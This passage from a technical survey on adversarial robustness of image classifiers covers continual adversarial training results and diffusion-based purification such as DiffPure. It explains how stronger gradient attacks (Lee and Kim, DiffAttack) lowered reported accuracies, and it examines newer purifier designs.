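| Attack used in each update | Unaltered | All four attacks | Last update | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| newest only | 90.4% | 2.5% | 3.1 hours | 16.1 hours |
| newest only, with penalty | 90.5% | 19.2% | 4.2 hours | 27.9 hours |
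| one known attack per batch | 86.6% | 29.4% | 2.3 hours | 15.7 hours |
| one known attack per batch, with penalty | 87.6% | 34.9% | 3.4 hours | 26.9 hours |
| whichever known attack has the highest loss | 83.6% | 36.0% | 8.5 hours | 26.8 hours |
| all four from scratch, highest loss | 84.3% | 37.4% | 61.1 hours | 61.1 hours |

(When updates use one attack per batch, the attacks that currently cause the most errors come up most often.)

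The penalty greatly reduces forgetting when updates use only the newest attack. However, highest-loss updates without the penalty gave slightly better accuracy under all four attacks in the same total time. Newest-attack updates with the penalty responded faster to each new attack and gave four points more accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-100 and Imagenette, training from scratch did better than updating.

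The penalty also helps before any update. After training on L2 attacks alone, the network classified 31.3% of images correctly under all four attacks with the penalty and 1.2% without it. In a separate test on twelve attacks, a weaker penalty raised an L2-trained network's accuracy from 64.2% to 66.8% under JPEG attacks and from 45.1% to 48.8% under elastic ones. The share of images classified correctly under all twelve rose from 0.1% to 5.9%, so an attacker who could choose among them would still nearly always succeed.

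### Purifying images with a diffusion model

The best-known purifier is DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced. It has two steps:

1. Add random noise ε to the attacked image: x(t\*) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε. The setting t\* determines α, and a larger t\* means more noise.
2. Let a diffusion model remove the noise a little at a time, then classify the result.

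The diffusion model learns only from ordinary images, so it needs no information about the attack or the classifier. Nie and colleagues reason that noise hides the attacker's fine changes while leaving the object recognisable. They prove that adding noise always brings the distributions of ordinary and attacked images closer together.

The proof doesn't establish how close they get. With the usual noise schedule, a t\* of 0.1 adds noise with a standard deviation of about 43 on the 0-to-255 scale. This is far larger than an L∞ change of 8 to any one value, but changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 gives an L2 change of 443, about ten times as far as the noise typically moves the image in that direction. Much of the attack can therefore survive the noise, and whether it is removed depends on what the diffusion model does next.

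The best noise setting, t\*, also depends on the attack. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.075 for L∞, 0.1 for L2 and 0.15 for stAdv, so a defender who doesn't know the attack has to compromise. With t\* at 0.125, Nie and colleagues reported 70.0% accuracy under L∞ attacks, 70.9% under L2 and 55.0% under stAdv. PAT's accuracy under the same attacks was at most 30.2%, 34.9% and 64.5%, respectively.

These figures depend on attacking the whole defence, which is hard because computing a gradient through many denoising steps takes a lot of memory. Nie and colleagues therefore used the *adjoint method*, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) point out that errors in solving that equation can make the gradient inaccurate. They computed the gradient directly, using fewer, larger denoising steps where memory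 ran short, and averaged each gradient over 20 random runs because the noise differs every time. The table shows the effect on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255.

| Defence | Accuracy under the earlier method | Accuracy under Lee and Kim's attack |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 74.4% | 46.8% |
| GDMP, another diffusion purifier | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| DISCO, a purifier without diffusion | 47.2% | 0.0% |

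AutoAttack, the usual check for gradient masking, was also too weak to test DiffPure properly. Even with the better gradients, it left DiffPure with 63.6% accuracy, because its attacks suit deterministic defences and DiffPure is randomised.

The new figure puts DiffPure behind adversarial training instead of ahead of it. Nie and colleagues compared DiffPure with an adversarially trained network of the same size, which had 65.2% accuracy under L∞ attacks. But against L2 attacks with a budget of 0.5, DiffPure kept 79.5% accuracy, about the same as the best adversarially trained network of that size. This fits the calculation above, since an L2 change of 0.5 is only three or four times the typical effect of the noise.

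When Nie and colleagues removed the randomness from the denoising steps, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 70.6% to 39.9%, although accuracy on unaltered images rose slightly. Randomness may make the defence more robust, but it also makes the attacker's gradients less reliable, and this test can't separate the two effects.

Later work has mostly confirmed that the early tests were too easy. *DiffAttack* (2023) describes an attack built for diffusion purifiers (unrelated to the image-generating attack of the same name in the last section). A common shortcut is to compute the gradient as if the purifier left the image unchanged, and *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains why this fails. The assumption is roughly true of blurring and JPEG compression, but a diffusion model visibly redraws even an unaltered image.

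Good tests also take a lot of computation. Räber and colleagues needed two days on two high-end graphics processors to attack a diffusion purifier with full gradients on 64 images that it had classified correctly. Worst-case accuracy fell to 14.1%, leaving nine images correctly classified. Some of the 55 failures may be due to chance, because a random purifier sometimes causes errors without any attack.

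*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which tests purifiers that protect AI agents reading web pages, has the same problem. On 20 pages, running the attack for longer lowered one purifier's accuracy by a further 15 points, so the original attack had stopped too early. On ten pages, two purifiers still had accuracies of 30% and 35% at an L∞ budget of 128/255. That budget lets an attacker turn every pixel under their control the same grey, so the attack may still have missed many changes that would have succeeded.

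Some newer defences try to improve the purifier. *ADBM* (2024) trains a diffusion model to turn noisy attacked images back into clean ones, and reports much better robustness to unseen attacks than adversarial training. But it needs attacked images in training, so it is less independent of the attack than DiffPure. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) adds a blurring step that also stops gradients from reaching the attacker, and credits this with much of the improvement against white-box attacks. This is deliberate gradient masking, and an attacker could replace the blocked step with an ordinary blur to compute gradients.

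Purification also works best on attacks that look like noise. Fog and smooth warps resemble normal picture content, so a small amount of added noise should leave them largely intact. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that DiffPure can't correct changes in colour. The diffusion attacks in the last section are also hard to remove.
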